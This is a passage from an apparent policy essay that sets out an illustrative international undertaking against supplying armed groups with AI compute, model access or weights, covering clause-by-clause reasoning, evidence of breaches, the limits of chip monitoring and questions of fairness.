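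> Clause 1: An armed group is an organised group that uses force without the lawful authority of any state. A listed group is an armed group on a Security Council sanctions list. A member that recognises an armed group as a government shall tell the other members and wait six months before supplying it.

Members could accept this clause without agreeing on who is a terrorist. Their companies would have to screen only for groups that the Council had managed to list, while governments could not supply any armed group. The drawback is that companies would have lighter duties regarding unlisted rebel groups, which are the majority.

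The waiting period exists because a sponsor can recognise its clients as a government and then arm them, as France did in Libya. About three months passed between the two steps, so a six-month wait would have covered that case. It would also delay help to a new government that deserved it.

> Clause 2: No member shall provide an armed group in another state with computing power, model weights or access to a model, or pay or direct anyone else to do so.

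This ban has no minimum size, so it covers even a single account or a small model that a defence ministry has trained on missile data. To attract signatories, it lets members supply other governments, however abusive, and equip domestic militias, such as Congo's Wazalendo.

The clause makes no exception for helping rebels resist a massacre, the United States' main concern in the small-arms talks. The United States might refuse to sign without such an exception, but any state sponsoring an armed group could then claim it. As a compromise, members could require a state to announce in advance which group it would help and why. This would at least rule out secret supply, and the older law against intervention would still apply.

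> Clause 3: Each member shall require its companies to refuse listed groups and to check paying customers' names against the lists. If a member knows, or receives specific information, that a company under its jurisdiction is supplying any other armed group for use in fighting, the member shall order the company to keep its records, investigate, and reply within seven days. If the information is sound, the member shall stop the supply.

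Negotiators would probably argue most about how much a state must know to be liable. A state liable only for what it actually knew would have a reason not to investigate, but no state with a large cloud industry would sign if it were liable for everything its companies did. Under clause 3, the duty begins when someone supplies specific information, such as a company's name, an account number or a network address, along with a reason for suspicion.

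A careless government escapes blame until somebody warns it. The state that sends the warning has to reveal some of what it knows, but not how it found out. Governments would also send false warnings to silence exiles, so the state that receives a warning has to investigate before it cuts anyone off permanently.

> Clause 4: Before a company publishes the weights of one of the world's most capable models, the member responsible shall test whether the model can help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, using a method the members have agreed on, and share the result. Each member may still allow publication.

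This is the text's largest concession. Mallaby would end open release, but MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to do so as a hidden attempt to hold back its AI industry. In July, Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* described China as moving towards closing its most capable models, but the draft rules of October stop well short of closing them.

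Other members could check whether a state had kept clause 4. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026) that researchers anywhere can test an open-weight model, so compliance with a shared standard doesn't depend on trust. The check comes too late to recall a dangerous model, but the next laboratory to repeat the test would catch a government that had hidden a bad result. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a working group of technical experts.

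> Clause 5: When a company refuses or bans a customer because of a link to an armed group, its government shall tell the other members within two days how the company recognised the customer, and may add the customer's name. A member shall consult before letting another company serve the same customer.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already report the export licences they refuse, and they consult each other before approving a sale that another member has refused. Under this undertaking, sharing the names of banned customers is optional because neither the United States nor China would trust all of the other's requests, so some banned customers will find another provider. The clause also has to cover only a narrow set of bans, because Anthropic alone banned more than a million accounts in the second half of 2025, and nobody could read that many notices.

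> Clause 6: This undertaking does not prevent anyone from providing services that people need for humanitarian aid or to meet basic needs. No member shall treat civilians as part of an armed group because they live where the group rules, or press companies to refuse service to a whole country.

About 74 million people live under the full control of armed groups and another 130 million live in areas that such groups contest, according to the ICRC's *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025). A cautious company could refuse service to all of them.

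In 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian work from its asset freezes. The United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022) records fourteen votes in favour and an abstention by India, which worried that terrorists would abuse the exemption. Chatham House's *Humanitarian exceptions* (2022) explains that the exemption covers commercial firms that provide services needed for aid work, such as insurers and freight companies. A cloud company that hosts an aid agency's translation model could argue that aid work needs its services too.

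However, the International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) notes that the Council did not create a blanket exemption. It named the kinds of humanitarian organisation that could rely on the exemption. That would not cover a mother in a rebel-held town who asks a chatbot about her child's fever, so clause 6 protects civilians like her directly. Fighters could exploit this by posing as civilians or taking over a clinic's account, but providers could still ban an account once its requests showed military use.

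> Clause 7: Members shall review this text every year. Any member may leave on six months' notice.

Letting states withdraw easily weakens the promise but makes it easier to sign. The yearly review is needed because the technology changes so fast. The UN Security Council reviews Resolution 1540 about every five years, but at the rate Epoch AI has estimated, the cost of a given AI task falls 169-fold in two years.

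### What evidence would show a breach?

Each kind of evidence reveals something different about compute, API access and weights.

| Evidence | Compute | API access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's records | Payer, hours and network addresses, rarely the content | The same, plus requests and answers while the provider keeps them | At most a record of the download |
| Captured devices | Login details and invoices | Saved conversations and API keys | The file itself |
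| Defectors | Who arranged the rental | Who handed over the account | Who delivered the drive |
| Intelligence | Payments and traffic to a data centre | Payments and traffic to a provider | Perhaps an order to send the file |
| UN experts | Records that a company or state agrees to share | The same | Captured copies and witnesses |

Provider records are the best evidence of API access, but providers delete them. With a 30-day storage period like Anthropic's, the conversations might already be gone when a complaint arrives two months after an attack. Clause 3 therefore requires a state to preserve the records before investigating.

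An API key found on a captured laptop can lead investigators to the provider's records. Each key belongs to one account, so the provider can match it to the person who paid. UN experts in Congo did something similar when they examined a radio taken from a Rwandan soldier. But the army that captured the laptop could have planted the key, so investigators would need the provider's logs to confirm that someone had used it from rebel territory.

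Capturing published weights from rebels does not show that a state supplied them, because the rebels could have downloaded them. A copy of an unpublished model would be much stronger evidence, but the suspected sponsor could claim that a thief had passed it on. This would be plausible, since company security is unlikely to keep out a well-resourced state, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. Developers could put a different hidden mark in each copy they hand over, which would at least show whose copy had leaked.

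Defectors can say who gave the order, which no log records, but they may exaggerate to please their new hosts. Intelligence services can follow payments and intercept messages, but they are reluctant to reveal their sources. Partly for that reason, the United States has not publicly proved its case against Chang Guang, the Chinese satellite company it accuses of helping the Houthis.

### Why monitoring chips misses small transfers

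Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns the large training runs that produce leading models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Inspectors could enforce these limits because such training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make.

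An armed group's work would fall below both thresholds. Fine-tuning an open-weight model might take 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/2,400 of the lower one. Eight fast chips running for a month would also stay just under the lower threshold. The draft deliberately lets people keep using existing models, which is mostly what armed groups do with AI.

Lower thresholds would not solve this. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but might be able to after five years of serious effort. Such a verification system could establish that a computation was of a permitted kind, but not that the customer was a rebel, because translating a speech takes the same arithmetic whoever asks for it. Satellites help even less, since they show where a data centre is but nothing about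 its customers.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites. Events that could trigger a closer look include unusual patterns of computing, missing reports, training above an agreed threshold and a credible report from a third party. A shell company with eight chips would set off none of the first three, so the third-party report is the trigger that could catch an armed group.

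### How a veto ended the monitoring of North Korea

From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated how North Korea evaded the Security Council's sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, which thirteen members supported, and China abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*). The eight experts stopped work on 30 April (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*).

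Russia said the panel relied on headlines and poor photographs and had become a weapon of the West. The American delegate pointed out that the panel had recently begun to report Russia's violations. Russia was buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The veto left the sanctions in force but ended the panel's investigations for the Council.

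A permanent member that backed an armed group could likewise veto one of the regular renewals that a panel on AI would need. It would be most tempted to do so when the panel had found evidence of a breach.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Joint Statement on the Report Covering DPRK Cyber and IT Worker Activities* (2025) names the eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, that set up the team in October 2024 as a replacement outside the UN. No single government can veto the team's work in the Security Council. The team's 2025 report described how North Korean programmers get jobs abroad under false identities and collect their pay through shell companies, some of them registered in the United States. An armed group renting servers would use much the same methods.

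38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) praises the evidence that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) drew from governments, companies and public sources. But it finds that the team described many separate transactions without showing how they formed a network, which left poorly staffed governments to work that out. The team also has no Russian or Chinese members, so both countries can dismiss it as partisan. An AI undertaking could avoid the worst faults of both arrangements by having members appoint experts for fixed terms and letting those experts publish unless most members objected.

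### Rebels, a shell company and a third state

Suppose a government is fighting rebels who are not on any UN list. A neighbouring state sponsors the rebels, and its intelligence service sets up a trading company in a third country with a hired local director. The company rents a server with eight H100 chips for six months, which costs about $100,000 at three dollars per chip-hour. That is a third of what Congo pays the Wazalendo in a month. The intelligence service gives the login to the rebels, who run an open-weight model on the server to study drone footage and choose where to ambush army convoys.

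Renting is the obvious method. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import chips. The company is not on any list, so it passes the check in clause 3, and eight chips are far below the American licensing threshold.

The army then captures a laptop with the server's address and login. The address belongs to a data centre in the third country, and the victim's government sends that country a warning. So far the third country has not broken the undertaking, and it has probably not broken customary law either. If it ignores the warning, it breaches clause 3. The data centre has broken no international rule, though its own country may punish it if it skipped the name check.

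The sponsor state breached clause 2 when it handed over the login. It also broke the older rule against intervention, because an intelligence service's acts are the acts of its state. But the laptop shows only that the rebels used the server, and the data centre's records lead to the trading company. To link the company to the sponsor, investigators need the company's bank records, which may be in a fourth country, or the director's testimony, or an intercepted message.

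The victim could take the sponsor to the International Court of Justice if both had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Many sponsors have not, and in 2006 the Court dismissed a suit by Congo against Rwanda for that reason. If a case went ahead, the judges would want strong proof because the charge is so serious. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court allowed a victim to rely more on circumstantial evidence when the other state controlled the place where the proof was. The victim could ask to do the same for orders held in the sponsor's files, but it would still need enough evidence to make the inference convincing.

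So the victim could probably get the server switched off within a week or two but probably couldn't prove who had paid for it. For that reason, the duty to stop the supply applies whoever is behind the company. The sponsor could open another company for a few thousand dollars. But if the third country shared the director's name and the payment details under clause 5, the second company would be easier to spot, and the sponsor would have to find new people and a new bank each time.

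### Would it be fair?

Some governments would see the undertaking as a way for the United States and China to keep their lead, and more ambitious proposals do risk that. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests that states without a certified system for regulating advanced AI should not be allowed to import the best chips. The international agency he proposes would also share the benefits of AI, but a country with few regulators would first lose access to the chips and might wait a long time for the benefits. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of only the United States and China.

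The illustrative text does not limit any state's own AI or put conditions on its chip imports. It would still give the United States and China considerable influence, because their companies would issue most of the refusals and the two governments would learn about customers worldwide. Importing countries could reasonably ask for seats among the experts and for a rule that refused customers get a reason and a chance to appeal.

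The complaint that such a pact protects abusive governments is harder to answer. Clause 2 would stop a member from helping people who had taken up arms against a tyrant, while the tyrant could go on buying AI for surveillance. International law already favours governments in this way, but the undertaking would make that bias easier to enforce. Members could add a ban on supplying AI that they know a government will use for genocide or war crimes, as the Arms Trade Treaty does for weapons, but some important states would probably then refuse to sign. At a minimum, a member should reject any warning whose evidence shows only peaceful opposition.

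Poorer countries also have a practical worry that providers will leave, since most of the people who live under armed groups are in such countries and a nervous provider loses little money by withdrawing. At a Council meeting on Resolution 1540, the United Nations recorded differences over export controls and the peaceful use of technology, and an AI pact would revive them. Qi Haotian argues in the Brookings essays that US-China cooperation should build other countries' capacity and not exclude them from technology. Clause 6 forbids members from pressing companies to refuse whole countries, but it can't make a company stay. So richer members would have to pay for some of the customer checks, or guarantee hospitals and universities access through a provider that had agreed to serve them.
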